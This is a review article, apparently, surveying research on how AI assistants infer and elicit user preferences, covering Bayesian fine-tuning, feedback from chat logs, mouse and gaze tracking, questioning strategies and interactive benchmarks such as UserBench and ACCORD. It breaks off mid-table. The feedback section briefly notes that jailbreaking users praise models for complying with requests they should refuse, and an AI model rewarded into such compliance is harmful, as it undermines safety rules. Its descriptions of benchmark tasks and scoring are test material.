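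The skill carried over to related tasks. Gemma trained on Bayesian flight data scored 66% on hotel recommendations, which had the same format but different features, compared with 53% after oracle teaching and 37% without training. The researchers also tested web shopping, where users look for real products with properties such as "machine washable" and nobody can list all possible preferences in advance. The scores were 73%, 61% and 54%, in the same order. Training directly on the shopping task gave 84%, so the transfer was incomplete, but it required no shopping data.

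Real people were harder to predict. Qiu and colleagues asked 500 participants to rate how much they cared about each flight feature and then to choose flights accordingly. Their choices matched their ratings only 60% of the time. Carelessness may explain some of the mismatch, but the ratings were also crude. For example, a single weight for duration can't describe a traveller who tolerates any flight under eight hours but hates anything longer.

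With these participants, the untrained models did well from the start, because most people wanted cheap flights and the models' default predictions already matched that preference. The untrained models did not improve over the rounds, while the models with Bayesian training did. Still, the trained models ended up ahead in only some of the three model families. Learning from choices therefore matters most for users with unusual tastes, and an evaluation on typical customers may show little benefit from it.

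The trained models also beat the Bayesian Assistant on human users. This isn't very surprising, because the Assistant doesn't allow for users' mistakes. A version that modeled users as noisily rational, with a finite β, would probably have done better.

### Does the trained model hold beliefs about the user?

A model could copy the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations without keeping any estimate of what the user wants. To check for this, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked inside the trained models in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*. They asked whether a model acts like the Bayesian Assistant, whether it represents the same beliefs internally, whether it uses those beliefs, and whether it correctly turns them into a recommendation. Their main results are for Gemma.

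The model with Bayesian training matched the Bayesian Assistant's choice 84% of the time, and the oracle-trained model did so 69% of the time. The Bayesian-trained model's mistakes were also more sensible. When its choice differed from the Assistant's, it gave the Assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and the last choice 17%, compared with 48% and 26% for the oracle-trained model.

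To look for beliefs about the user, the researchers trained *linear probes*, simple programs that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity. The probes could recover roughly what the Bayesian Assistant would believe about the user from the middle layers of both trained models, and they were more precise after Bayesian training. They recovered almost nothing from the untrained model.

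But information can be present in a network without influencing its output, so Tsvilodub and colleagues altered the beliefs directly. They averaged the model's internal activity over 500 conversations in which the user had, say, a strong preference for low prices, and blended that average into the model's activity during a conversation with a different user. If the model uses its beliefs, it should recommend what the Bayesian Assistant would recommend to someone who wants low prices. They gave equal weight to cases where the recommendation should change and cases where it should stay the same, so a model unaffected by this intervention would score about 50%. The model with Bayesian training scored 77% and the oracle-trained one 52%.

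The oracle-trained model thus seems to store some knowledge of the user that it barely uses. In another experiment that supports this, the researchers fed the beliefs recovered by the probes into the Bayesian Assistant's own formula for choosing a flight. This raised the oracle-trained model's agreement with the Bayesian Assistant from 69% to 78%. For the model with Bayesian training, agreement rose only from 84% to 86%, so that model already uses its beliefs nearly as well as the formula does. Its remaining errors come mainly from beliefs that are less accurate than the Bayesian Assistant's.

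The evidence is incomplete. The blending worked only when it covered 33 tokens and eight layers at once, so the belief is spread out in a way nobody has yet mapped, and the recommendation followed the new belief in only 77% of cases. Still, the results suggest that training on correct answers can leave a model with knowledge of the user that it doesn't fully act on, which is one way PrefEval's models could know a preference and still violate it.

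### One preference behind many actions

Everyday evidence is more varied than the flight task, which shows the same four features in every round. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (Yoon, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes a user who books a cheap restaurant, visits a free attraction and rents a compact car, then, without mentioning the class, asks an agent to book a flight. The agent should fill in "economy", although nothing in the history concerns flights.

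Agents do such things through *tool calls*, which are instructions to other programs. A call consists of a function, such as a flight search, and arguments, such as the destination and the class. Yoon and colleagues built a benchmark, MPT, in which users leave out arguments that depend on their preferences. It has 4,695 test items based on 459 histories, with an average of 15 conversations each, and covers five preferences: low cost, high cost, a favourite celebrity, saving energy at home, and doing things alone. The items come in three types:

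- In *recall*, the missing argument appears several times in the history, so the agent can copy it.
- In *induction*, it appears once. That could be a coincidence, so the agent has to check whether other actions point the same way.
- In *transfer*, it never appears, as in the flight example.

The table shows average F1 scores for five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on requests that give no further context. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and falls when an agent leaves out arguments or gets them wrong.

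| What the agent receives | Recall | Induction | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 49 | 39 | 18 |
| Retrieved passages | 31 | 30 | 15 |
| A-MEM, a system of linked notes | 64 | 56 | 13 |
| PREFINE, a tested hypothesis | 78 | 72 | 32 |

As in earlier sections, retrieval does badly because a search for "flight" won't find a mention of a compact car. A-MEM helps when the argument is in the history, but not when the agent has to generalize.

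In PREFINE, the researchers' own method, a language model proposes a short description of the user's preference after each conversation. A verifier, also a language model, compares the description with everything the user has done so far. It checks whether the evidence supports the description, whether the description is general enough to cover new situations, whether an agent could act on it, and whether it fits the user's behaviour over time. If the description fails, the verifier gives feedback and the first model tries again, up to five times.

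Most of the gain comes from checking the descriptions. In a test with three models, unverified descriptions scored 22 on requests without context, worse than the 30 for the full history. Five rounds of rewriting without a verifier reduced the score to 13, while five rounds with one raised it to 58. An unchecked summary can record a coincidence as a preference, which may also explain why GPT-5.2 gained nothing in *APeB* from turning the history into a list of preferences.

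Even so, 32 is a low score for transfer, and MPT makes the inference easier than it would be in real life. Many of its users are composites of unrelated conversations that express the same preference. In every history, more actions support the preference than conflict with it. A real person might fly economy in order to afford good restaurants, and an agent that inferred they also wanted cheap restaurants would be wrong. "Doing things alone" may not be a preference either, because someone who books one seat may have nobody to travel with that day.

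### Complaints, corrections and thanks

A user who reacts to a reply reveals something that a choice from a list doesn't, namely what was wrong with it. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied such reactions in WildChat and in LMSYS-chat-1M, a collection of conversations from a website where people compare models. They distinguish five kinds:

- The user rephrases the request.
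- The user points out that the reply is wrong.
- The user points this out and explains how to correct it.
- The user asks for something that was missing.
- The user praises the reply.

Liu and colleagues checked every user message after the first in 108 conversations for feedback. In WildChat, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback, and so did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. In LMSYS, the proportion rose from 43 of 74 second messages to 24 of 25 messages from the fifth onwards. Most of the feedback was negative, and praise was rare.

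These figures overstate how common feedback is in general. The LMSYS conversations came from an earlier study that selected them because they contained feedback. In the WildChat sample, 29 of the 34 conversations had at least four user messages, whereas most WildChat conversations have only one. The definition is also broad enough to count "Could you label the y-axis in this plot?" as negative feedback, though the user may have been happy with the plot and just thought of the next step.

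Silence is even harder to interpret. Someone who leaves after one reply may be satisfied or may have given up, and the logs look the same in both cases.

Praise was a poor guide to quality. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, because some users thank a model for complying with a request it should have refused. In LMSYS, many of these requests were attempts at *jailbreaking*, in which a user tries to persuade a model to break its safety rules and uses praise as encouragement. Training a model to repeat whatever users praised would therefore partly train it to comply with requests it should refuse.

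### Learning from what users complain about

Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on negative feedback. They took replies that had drawn a complaint and used a stronger model, GPT-4o mini, to write new ones in two ways. In one, the model was given only the original request. In the other, it was also given the first reply and the user's complaint. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations with the new replies.

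The comparison had opposite results on two benchmarks. On MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions with one follow-up each, training on replies that took the content of the complaints into account improved three of the four models and left the other unchanged. On WildBench, which has long, detailed requests from real users, it made all four models worse. The WildBench score for Mistral trained on WildChat data fell from 52 to 32.

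Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants. A model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may then follow the instructions less closely. The same habit can be useful when a question is short and vague.

The training method could easily produce this habit. Suppose a user asks for a pasta recipe, gets one with bacon, and replies that it should be vegan. The new vegan recipe then becomes the example answer to the original request, so the model learns to give vegan pasta recipes to people who never asked for them. A comparison of the replies also supports this explanation. A *reward model*, a program that predicts how much people will like a reply, compared the two new versions for LMSYS. Given only the original request, it rated the version written with the complaint higher 19% of the time. Given the complaint as well, it did so 48% of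 the time.

The vegan recipe is an example from *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), which disputes the conclusion that feedback is too noisy to be useful. They had a language model sort real feedback by whether it should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and only 48% qualified. The rest is noise for general training, but it is probably the more valuable half for an assistant learning what one particular user likes, since the assistant can learn much more about the person than about pasta from a request for vegan food.

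Don-Yehiya and colleagues then tested whether feedback of the general kind helps a model repair its replies. In part of the test, they inserted errors into replies, such as telling a user to delete all accounts instead of only the inactive ones. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86% of these errors when told only to improve the reply, and 96% when it also received feedback explaining the fix. In a smaller test, feedback indicating only that something was wrong raised the rate to 90%.

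With real feedback from conversation logs, the share of issues resolved rose from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. These figures are less reliable than the results for inserted errors, where the researchers knew the right answer. The model judge counted an issue as resolved if the new reply followed the feedback, which gives an obvious advantage to a model that has read the feedback. The judge's verdicts on real data also agreed only weakly with those of human annotators.

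Model judges can miss the improvements that feedback produces. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took cases where only the reply written with feedback fixed the problem, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether that reply or the one written without feedback was better. For Gemini's replies to real users, it chose the corrected one only 34% of the time. It tended to favour replies with better style, even when they still contained the error. Models were also worse at judging the problems they couldn't fix without help.

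This may explain part of what Liu and colleagues found, since they relied on a reward model and on GPT-4 as a judge. It can't explain all of it, because the same GPT-4 judge gave higher scores on MT-Bench. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also didn't train any models, and they removed the personal feedback that Liu and colleagues left in. The two studies are compatible if feedback helps repair the conversation in which it occurs but harms general training when developers treat one user's wishes as everyone's.

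### Mouse movements and gaze

Most users never comment on a response or rate it. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, cite an estimate that only 1% to 3% of users give ratings such as a thumbs-up. They looked instead for a signal that every reader produces through mouse and eye movements.

The IFLLM dataset covers 1,336 questions from 59 paid online workers. The workers chose topics they wanted to learn about, asked language models questions and rated the answers. In about half the tasks, they compared two answers side by side. A website recorded the mouse's position roughly ten times a second and used the worker's webcam to estimate where on the page they were looking.

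The researchers then trained reward models to predict which of two answers the worker preferred. A model given just the text was right only 55% of the time. Large models without this training did no better, probably because all the answers came from good models and had few obvious flaws. Adding features such as how long the worker spent on each answer and how far down they read raised accuracy to 64%. People tended to spend more time on the answer they liked and to read more of it.

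The 64% is probably somewhat too high, because Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful features using the whole dataset, including the answers on which they later tested the model. Without this selection, accuracy was 61%. That is still an improvement, but predictions from the traces were wrong about four times in ten.

Mouse data was more informative than gaze data. Using only mouse features along with the text features gave 63%, and using only gaze gave 61%. The difference was larger when the researchers used the predictions to train eight small language models. Mouse data improved the models' answers by 0.35 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.12 for a reward model based on text alone. Adding gaze to the mouse data cut the gain to 0.19, perhaps because webcam estimates of gaze are imprecise.

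Several things other than preference affect these signals:

- With long answers, people have to move the mouse into the text box to scroll, so the mouse follows their reading closely. With short answers, it may rest anywhere, and gaze becomes more useful.
- The layout matters too. Workers read the answer on the left faster than the one on the right, and looked at different parts of it.
- Reading styles vary widely. Some people read steadily to the end, some jump back and forth, and some hardly read at all.

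Time spent reading is also ambiguous. A reader may linger on an answer because it is good or because it is confusing. The experiment probably made the signal clearer than it would be in ordinary use, because the workers had to spend at least 90 seconds on each topic and rate every answer, which gave them a reason to read both. In ordinary use, someone who wants a quick fact may stop after the first line because the answer was good.

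Collecting such data intrudes on users' privacy, however accurate the predictions are. The workers in this study agreed to be recorded, and the researchers kept no video. Chang and colleagues warn that their results may encourage companies to track users without consent. Companies are more likely to do this with mouse tracking, since it works better and needs no camera permission, so users may never notice it. A record of where someone paused can also reveal much more than which answer they preferred. It could show, for example, that someone who asked about headaches spent a minute on the paragraph about brain tumours.

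Yoon and colleagues call inferring preferences from tool calls a form of user profiling. A company could use the inferred preferences to steer people's choices instead of completing their requests. PREFINE stores the preferences it infers as a short text, which Yoon and colleagues recommend showing to users so that they can correct it. Users who disagree with the prediction of a reward model trained on mouse movements have no such text to correct.

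## How should a system ask about preferences?

An assistant can learn from one question what it would otherwise have to guess from months of clicks, and the user knows what they have disclosed. But every question takes the user's time, and people often can't say accurately what they prefer. A designer therefore has to decide which questions are worth asking and when to stop.

### From critiques to questions

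Some of the earliest systems asked people to react to examples instead of describing their tastes. *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (2011) explains that many people who search for a product don't know what is available or how the options differ, and that seeing examples helps them understand their own preferences. In *example critiquing*, the system shows some options and the user says what should be different, as in "I like this but cheaper." The FindMe systems of 1997 worked this way, and *Critiquing-based Modeling of Subjective Preferences* (2021) calls FindMe the first critiquing recommender.

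FindMe moved from the current example to one that fitted the critique better, without building a model of the user. Other systems, such as SmartClient (2000), added each critique to a lasting model of the user's preferences, which helps when critiques conflict. Someone who asks for a cheaper flight and then a faster one may not be able to have both, but a system that remembers both requests can look for a compromise. *Textual Explanations and Critiques in Recommendation Systems* (2022) cites studies from 2005 to 2008 in which critiquing helped users make more accurate decisions.

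A critique in everyday language can be hard to use as a search query because its words may not describe what the user wants. Someone who says "It looks too casual" is asking for a fancier place. The method in *It doesn't look good for a date* (2021) turns such critiques into positive preferences before searching. With one of two search methods, this more than doubled the precision of the top result.

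Conversational recommenders ask users questions about their preferences. *When and How to Ask* (Xia, Zhang and Wang, 2026) divides these questions into two kinds. An *attribute question* asks about a feature, such as a film's genre. An *item question* shows particular films and asks the user to judge them, compare them or choose between them. According to the paper, most existing systems use one kind throughout the conversation.

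### Letting a language model ask

With a language model, nobody has to write the questions in advance. Li and colleagues, whose GPT-4 experiment appears in the first section, call their approach *generative active task elicitation* (GATE). They want a method that takes little effort from the user and predicts the user's real choices closely. In their experiments, they held the time roughly constant and compared how closely the predictions matched those choices.

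Each of 388 paid participants had five minutes to convey their preferences on one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. GPT-4 asked some of them open questions and others yes-or-no questions, and gave a third group invented examples to judge. A comparison group wrote a paragraph of instructions instead. For articles, two further groups labelled real news stories. The program drew one group's stories at random and selected the other's to cover a range of topics. Selecting examples for people to label is called *active learning*.

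Afterwards, the participants judged a new set of articles, situations or addresses, and GPT-4 predicted their judgements from what they had told it. If GPT-4 gave a probability of 0.8 that a participant would say yes, it scored 0.8 if they did and 0.2 if they didn't. Li and colleagues recalculated the score for each minute of the conversation and measured the area under the curve of improvement over time, so earlier gains count for more. For example, a single gain of 0.1 gives an area of 0.4 over the five minutes if it comes after one minute, but only 0.1 if it comes after four.

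Yes-or-no questions did better than written paragraphs on all three subjects, although the sample was too small to establish this for the question about stolen bread. Open questions did particularly well for articles, significantly outperforming both ways of labelling real stories. By the researchers' count, GPT-4's questions beat written paragraphs in seven of ten comparisons on the area measure and six of ten on the final score.

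Participants found answering questions no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less so, especially when they only had to say yes or no or judge an example. They also overestimated how well their paragraphs described their preferences. Those who wrote about articles rated their coverage at 5.3 out of 7 on average, but only at 3.9 after seeing the articles they had to judge. Among those who wrote about the stolen bread, the average rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8.

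For email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the written paragraphs than with no information. This may be noise, but some participants broke rules they had written. One wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk and later accepted "user@domain.edu". Asking this participant to judge an address ending in .edu would have revealed the exception. That may be why invented examples were the only kind of question that significantly improved predictions about email addresses.

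Being questioned might also change people's opinions. Li and colleagues compared the later judgements of people whom GPT-4 had questioned with those of people who had written a paragraph, and found no shift. But each method had at most 31 participants per topic, so the comparison could have missed a small effect. It could also have missed changes in opposite directions that cancelled out.

### How much can a question reveal?

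GATE tells GPT-4 to ask the most informative question, but nothing in the method calculates how informative a question is. *Expected information gain* does this. It is the uncertainty about the preference before the question, minus the average uncertainty that will remain after the answer:

EIG(*q*) = H(θ) − Σ P(*a* | *q*) × H(θ | *q*, *a*)

Here *q* is the question, the sum runs over every possible answer *a*, and H is the entropy in bits, as in the second section. The formula averages over answers because the system has to choose a question before it knows the user's answer.

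Suppose again that a traveller is equally likely to be price-minded, time-minded or indifferent, and that everyone answers truthfully:

| Question | Answers | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| "Is price your main concern?" | Yes (1/3), no (2/3) | 0.92 bits |
| "Is it price, time or neither?" | Each answer 1/3 | 1.58 bits |
| "Would you like a good flight?" | Yes (always) | 0 bits |

The price question removes all uncertainty if the user says yes. If they say no, two equally likely types remain, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. On average, 0.667 of the original 1.585 bits remain, so the gain is 0.92 bits. The three-way question always identifies the type. The last question reveals nothing, because all three types would give the same answer.

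If users of every type answer the price question wrongly one time in ten, the expected gain drops from 0.92 to 0.48 bits. Showing the three flights from the second section and letting the user pick one would yield only 0.24 bits on average, because users in that example often pick a flight that doesn't match their type.

A question with a high expected gain can be useless. If only one airline flies to the user's destination, once a day, learning the user's type will not change the booking. Calculating expected gain also requires a list of possible preferences and the probability of each answer, and both are hard to supply for an open conversation.

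### Combining the calculation with a language model

Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, divide the work between GPT-4, which handles the language, and a statistical model, which chooses the questions. Their system, OPEN, learns which news articles a user would like:

1. GPT-4 lists ten features that an article might have, such as whether it discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance.
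2. The statistical model draws a set of imaginary users, each with ten weights that show how much they like or dislike each feature. Their tastes vary most on the features that GPT-4 ranked highest.
3. The model considers every possible comparison between two options with two features each, and chooses the one with the highest expected information gain.
4. GPT-4 turns the comparison into an ordinary question and invents an example article for each option.
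5. The user picks an option, and the model gives more weight to the imaginary users who would probably have picked the same one.

The last step is Bayesian updating with the noisily rational rule from the second section. To predict which of two real articles the user would prefer, GPT-4 identifies each article's features, and the model adds up the weights of those features.

About 40 people tried each version for five minutes and then chose one *New York Times* article from each of 15 pairs. The statistical model predicted these choices better from answers to OPEN's comparisons than from answers to comparisons that GPT-4 had thought up by itself. It also predicted the choices better than GPT-4 did from the same answers.

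But when GPT-4 made the predictions, open questions worked far better than comparisons of either kind. An open answer can contain much more information than a choice between A and B, but OPEN's statistical model can't interpret it. A system that could update its estimate of a user's preferences from open answers might outperform OPEN.

The language model was necessary too. In a version without GPT-4's wording, participants had to interpret the bare features themselves and conveyed their preferences significantly less well. One wrote, "I was thoroughly confused".

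OPEN is designed to learn as much as possible about the user, but someone looking for dinner only needs one good restaurant. *Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (Austin, Korikov and colleagues, 2024) introduces PEBOL, a system designed to find one such item. For each item, PEBOL keeps two numbers, α for evidence that the user would like it and β for evidence that they wouldn't. Both start at 1, and PEBOL estimates how much the user would like the item as α / (α + β).

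Before each question, PEBOL picks an item to ask about. One method, *Thompson sampling*, draws a random value for each item from the range consistent with the evidence about it, and picks the item with the highest value. This favours items the user will probably like, but can also pick ones it is uncertain about. GPT-3.5 then finds an aspect in the item's description that it has not asked about yet and turns it into a question such as "Are you interested in movies with patriotic themes?"

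After the user answers yes or no, a smaller language model estimates the probability *w* that each item fits the answer. PEBOL adds *w* to the item's α and 1 − *w* to its β. If the user says yes to patriotic films, PEBOL's estimate for a war film with *w* = 0.9 rises from 0.5 to 0.63, and its estimate for a film with *w* = 0.1 falls to 0.37. One answer changes the estimates for the whole catalogue, and the user never has to rate films they haven't seen.

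Austin and colleagues tested PEBOL with simulated users who each liked exactly one of 100 items. A list of recommendations scores 1 if that item comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, or 0 if the item is outside the top ten. Random recommendations would score about 0.03.

| After ten questions | PEBOL, best version | GPT-3.5 alone | Gemini Pro alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
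| Films | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Recipes | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

PEBOL clearly did better than the same language model used alone, but its lead over the newer Gemini Pro was small except in the restaurant tests. Several rules for picking items had similar scores, including one that always chose the most uncertain item. Avoiding repetition mattered more. When GPT-3.5 was not given a list of the aspects it had already asked about, the restaurant score with Thompson sampling dropped from 0.27 to 0.16.

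### What a system can know before it asks

OPEN and PEBOL learn about each user without using other people's answers. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) use other people's answers to shorten the conversation with a new user. Their system, CAPE, deals with how an assistant should explain things to different users. For example, an assistant asked about back pain should give a physical therapist anatomical detail and give a patient without medical training plain advice.

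CAPE first learns from complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. If people who dislike a conversational tone tend to like formal definitions, then a user's answer about tone also helps predict what they want from definitions. The system can therefore choose the question that reveals most about the user's preferences overall, even if the system is more uncertain about a different preference.

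In the tests, a simulated user typically cared about two to four of 15 possible preferences, and CAPE could ask five questions to find out which. GPT-4.1 then answered a medical, mathematical, social or common-sense question for that user. The scores below are averages over the four subjects. A generic answer scores 0, and an answer based on the user's complete profile scores 100.

| Method | Score |
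|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to ask informative questions | 25 |
| The same model after reinforcement learning | 68.5 |
| Average preferences of other users, no questions | 75.5 |
| CAPE | 80.8 |

An assistant that asked nothing and gave everyone what the average user wants would come within about 5 points of CAPE, though Bose and colleagues emphasize CAPE's lead over reinforcement learning. They also report that CAPE needs far fewer questions than reinforcement learning for the same result, more than 15 times fewer on two subjects. On both, reinforcement learning with five questions scored lower than using the average user's preferences, so much of the reduction probably comes from information about what people generally want.

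Choosing questions adaptively helped only a little. When the system had information about which preferences go together, five adaptive questions worked about as well as six random ones. Without that information, asking more questions hardly improved the score.

These averages don't show how much some users benefit from being asked. In one example, two users give opposite answers about conversational tone. CAPE then asks one about humour and the other about formal definitions, and finds all three of each user's preferences. The model trained by reinforcement learning asks both users the same five questions and finds one of the first user's preferences and none of the second's.

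### Broad questions first, specific items later

In the survey by Xia and colleagues, 328 people chose between possible replies from a recommender in eight scenarios, where the user's wishes ranged from vague to precise. People mostly preferred attribute questions when the wishes were vague and item questions when they were concrete. Only 21% thought attribute questions would work in all situations, and only 25% thought item questions would.

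Expected information gain may explain the change. When thousands of films are still possible, a question about genre can rule out most of them, while a choice between two films reveals little about the rest. Once only a few similar films remain, they may share every attribute the system would ask about, but the user can still compare them directly. In one annotated dialogue, the assistant starts with "What kinds of movies do you usually enjoy?" and later asks the user to choose between *What We Do in the Shadows* and *Jojo Rabbit*.

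However, the survey measured which questions people liked, which may not be the ones that lead to better recommendations. Xia and colleagues also had annotators study real conversations about films. In 47% of the turns that called for a question, the annotators favoured a mixture of the two kinds. They often disagreed about whether a question was needed at all. Their agreement on this was only 0.24, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.53 on which kind of question to ask.

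Annotators chose the best of several newly generated questions and rated it above the original reply about nine times in ten, but the comparison favoured the new questions because only the best of them was compared. Results from a recommender that Xia and colleagues trained on these annotations give weaker support. The full version, which had separate components for different kinds of question, included the right film in its top ten 31.4% of the time. A simpler version without these components did so 33.5% of the time, although it was worse at identifying which replies the annotators preferred.

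Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, trained a model to move from broad questions to specific ones. They started with complete profiles of people's tastes in films. A language model ordered the contents of each profile from general to specific and wrote a question that would reveal each piece. The researchers then deleted the pieces one by, one beginning with the most specific. Each deletion produced a training example that paired the remaining profile with the question that would recover the missing piece. The model learned to ask about genre and era first, then directors, and finally details such as special effects.

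In the test, the model asked a simulated user up to ten questions, and the researchers compared the profile it built with the original. Training raised two measures of overlap between the texts, ROUGE from 0.40 to 0.68 and BLEU from 0.28 to 0.49. But the comparison was with an untrained model, which may have asked many questions about things the profile didn't mention. The improvement may therefore come from learning which topics the profiles contain rather than from the order of the questions.

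### When is a question worth its cost?

An agent that works for the same person for months can use one answer many times. In *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue that the agent should therefore count the benefit to future tasks when deciding whether to ask. In their example, asking about a preferred aeroplane seat carries a penalty of 0.15, and knowing the answer improves each booking by 0.05. An agent that considers only the current booking never asks, because the penalty exceeds the benefit by 0.10. Over four bookings, the total benefit of 0.20 exceeds the penalty.

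Their method, APA, estimates how much each missing preference would improve future tasks and subtracts the cost of asking. This cost covers both the user's effort and the risk of disclosing personal information. The researchers tested it on simulated users who booked travel, ordered meals, shopped and arranged meetings. The table shows the results for ten tasks per user:

| When the agent asks | Questions | Total benefit | After costs |
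|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 6.29 | 6.29 |
| About everything it may ask | 13.5 | 7.26 | 4.92 |
| When a language model considers the fact important | 11.3 | 7.08 | 5.63 |
| When the current task justifies it | 2.0 | 6.85 | 6.66 |
| When future tasks justify it (APA) | 3.7 | 7.11 | 6.76 |

Asking about everything produced the most useful results, but it was worse overall than asking nothing once the researchers counted the penalties they had assigned to asking. If those penalties had been less than about two fifths as large, asking about everything would have been better than asking nothing.

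Over 10 tasks, APA and the rule based on the current task did not differ significantly after correction for multiple tests. Over 20 tasks, 34.4% of the affordable preferences worth knowing were worth asking about only because the agent could reuse them. APA acquired 80.3% of these, while the rule acquired 5.1%. Among users with such preferences, APA scored significantly higher after costs (13.73 versus 13.46).

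Wang and colleagues also calculated an ideal policy that knew the users' answers and future tasks in advance. It acquired only 45% of these preferences, which suggests that APA asks too much. It also never asked about a preference before the first task in which the answer was useful, so the results don't show that an agent should ask early. The agent can wait until the user books a flight, and then ask a question that is worth asking only because the answer will also help with later tasks.

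None of these experiments measures how many questions real users will put up with. The participants in GATE and OPEN were paid to answer for five minutes, and simulated users never quit. Participants did complain about repetition. One who tried GPT-4's open questions in the study by Handa and colleagues wrote that the chatbot "continued to ask the same exact question". A system also has to use the answers well. Bose and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 29% of attempts to elicit preferences led to a response that suited the user less than a generic one.

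Some questions take effort to answer and reveal almost nothing. Users can't rate a film they have never heard of, and they may not have formed a preference yet on the matter in question. In one medical example from Bose and colleagues, a model trained by reinforcement learning asked eight different users the same first three questions. Each user answered four of its five questions by saying they had no strong preference, but the model did not change its approach. A system can use such a reply as a sign to try another subject.

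Even a confident answer may not match what the person later chooses. Handa and colleagues asked participants to rank the features of news articles by importance and found that these rankings predicted their choices poorly. The participants may still have understood their own preferences, since a ranking can show that someone puts science above politics but not by how much. OPEN's estimates also predicted choices less well when the researchers reduced them to a ranking. The ratings in the previous section's flight study, which often failed to match people's choices, may also have been too crude. Before relying on a stated rule, a system could test it with a case near its edge, such as an email address that ends in .edu.

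## What happens when preferences come out bit by bit during a task?

PrefEval and RealPref give every model the same finished conversation before it answers. Someone planning a real trip has usually not said everything yet, so what an assistant learns depends on what it asks. Interactive benchmarks reproduce this with a simulated user. Two assistants with the same task can then end up with different evidence. For example, one may ask about layovers and learn that the user hates them, while the other never finds out. A bad booking may mean that the assistant asked too little, misunderstood the answer, or understood it and still chose badly.

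### UserBench

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserBench*, built a test of this kind around travel planning. A typical task runs as follows:

1. The user names the trip and what it requires, such as a flight and a hotel, but gives no preferences.
2. The agent has 20 turns, in which it can talk to the user, search a database or submit an answer.
3. If the agent asks a specific question about something the user cares about, the user replies with a hint. A user who wants direct flights might mention a tightly packed schedule and a liking for routes that "minimize transit time."
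4. If the agent asks something broad, such as "Do you have any preferences for the car?", the user only asks it to be more specific.
5. After three turns in a row without a successful question, the user volunteers a randomly chosen preference, again as a hint.
6. A correct search returns 18 options for one part of the trip. Three satisfy all the user's preferences, ten violate at least one, and five are unusable, such as a flight that takes 1,000 hours.

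GPT-4o simulates the user. Qian and colleagues wanted each hint to imply its preference unambiguously, so the hints are fairly easy to interpret. Much of the difficulty is in getting the hints and finding an option that fits all of them.

The cheapest of the three suitable options earns 1 point, the other two earn 0.8, and anything else earns 0. The score is the average over the parts of the trip. If the agent picks a suitable flight that isn't the cheapest, and a hotel without the king-size bed the user wants, it scores (0.8 + 0) / 2 = 0.4.

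In a second setting, the agent may submit several options for each part, and only the best one counts. If its flights include the cheapest suitable one and its best hotel is suitable but more expensive than the cheapest, it scores (1 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.9. Unsuitable options don't lower the score.

The table shows the scores and the share of all the user's preferences that came out in each way:

| Model | One option: score | Drawn out by asking | Volunteered | Several options: score | Drawn out by asking | Volunteered |
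|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 24% | 3% | 0.71 | 13% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.32 | 24% | 6% | 0.67 | 29% | 8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.31 | 26% | 8% | 0.61 | 31% | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.18 | 11% | 18% | 0.18 | 8% | 12% |

GPT-4o's score more than doubled when it could offer several options, even though it learned fewer of the user's preferences (15% instead of 27%). The higher score therefore doesn't reflect a better understanding of the user.

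An agent can score well in the second setting with little knowledge of the user. If it ignored the five unusable options and picked one of the other 13 at random, it would score 0.20 on average, about the same as Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B in the one-option setting. Five random picks would score 0.72, slightly more than GPT-4o. GPT-4o was still better than random picking at finding the cheapest suitable option, which its lists included 65% of the time, compared with 38% for five random picks. In real use, showing several options can be a good way to ask what the user prefers, but UserBench gives the agent credit before the user has chosen.

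Claude 4 Sonnet learned more of the preferences than GPT-4o in both settings but scored lower, so asking good questions isn't enough either. Models did worse when several preferences applied to the same part of the trip than when the same number was spread over more parts. Allowing more turns did not reliably help, because the extra conversation was often repetitive or off topic.

### Flexible, unavailable and late preferences

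UserBench's users have fixed preferences that they know from the start. *ACCORD* (2026) adds users who can compromise, who want something that doesn't exist, or who notice a preference only during the task. It has 100 shopping tasks in a simulated store with over a million products, and 100 travel tasks adapted from UserBench.

In one shopping task, the user wants protein powder. It must be dairy-free, which they don't mention at first. They would like it to be free of genetically modified ingredients, but would still give other products 4 out of 10 on that preference. They want strawberry flavour, which is unavailable, and would settle for vanilla. They also want a pack of 19 servings, but only realize this when the agent mentions that size.

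These are the average scores of five models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on tasks they completed with an ordinary prompt. A score of 1 means the agent fully met every preference of that kind.

| Kind of preference | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Stable but unstated | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Flexible | 0.89 | 0.85 |
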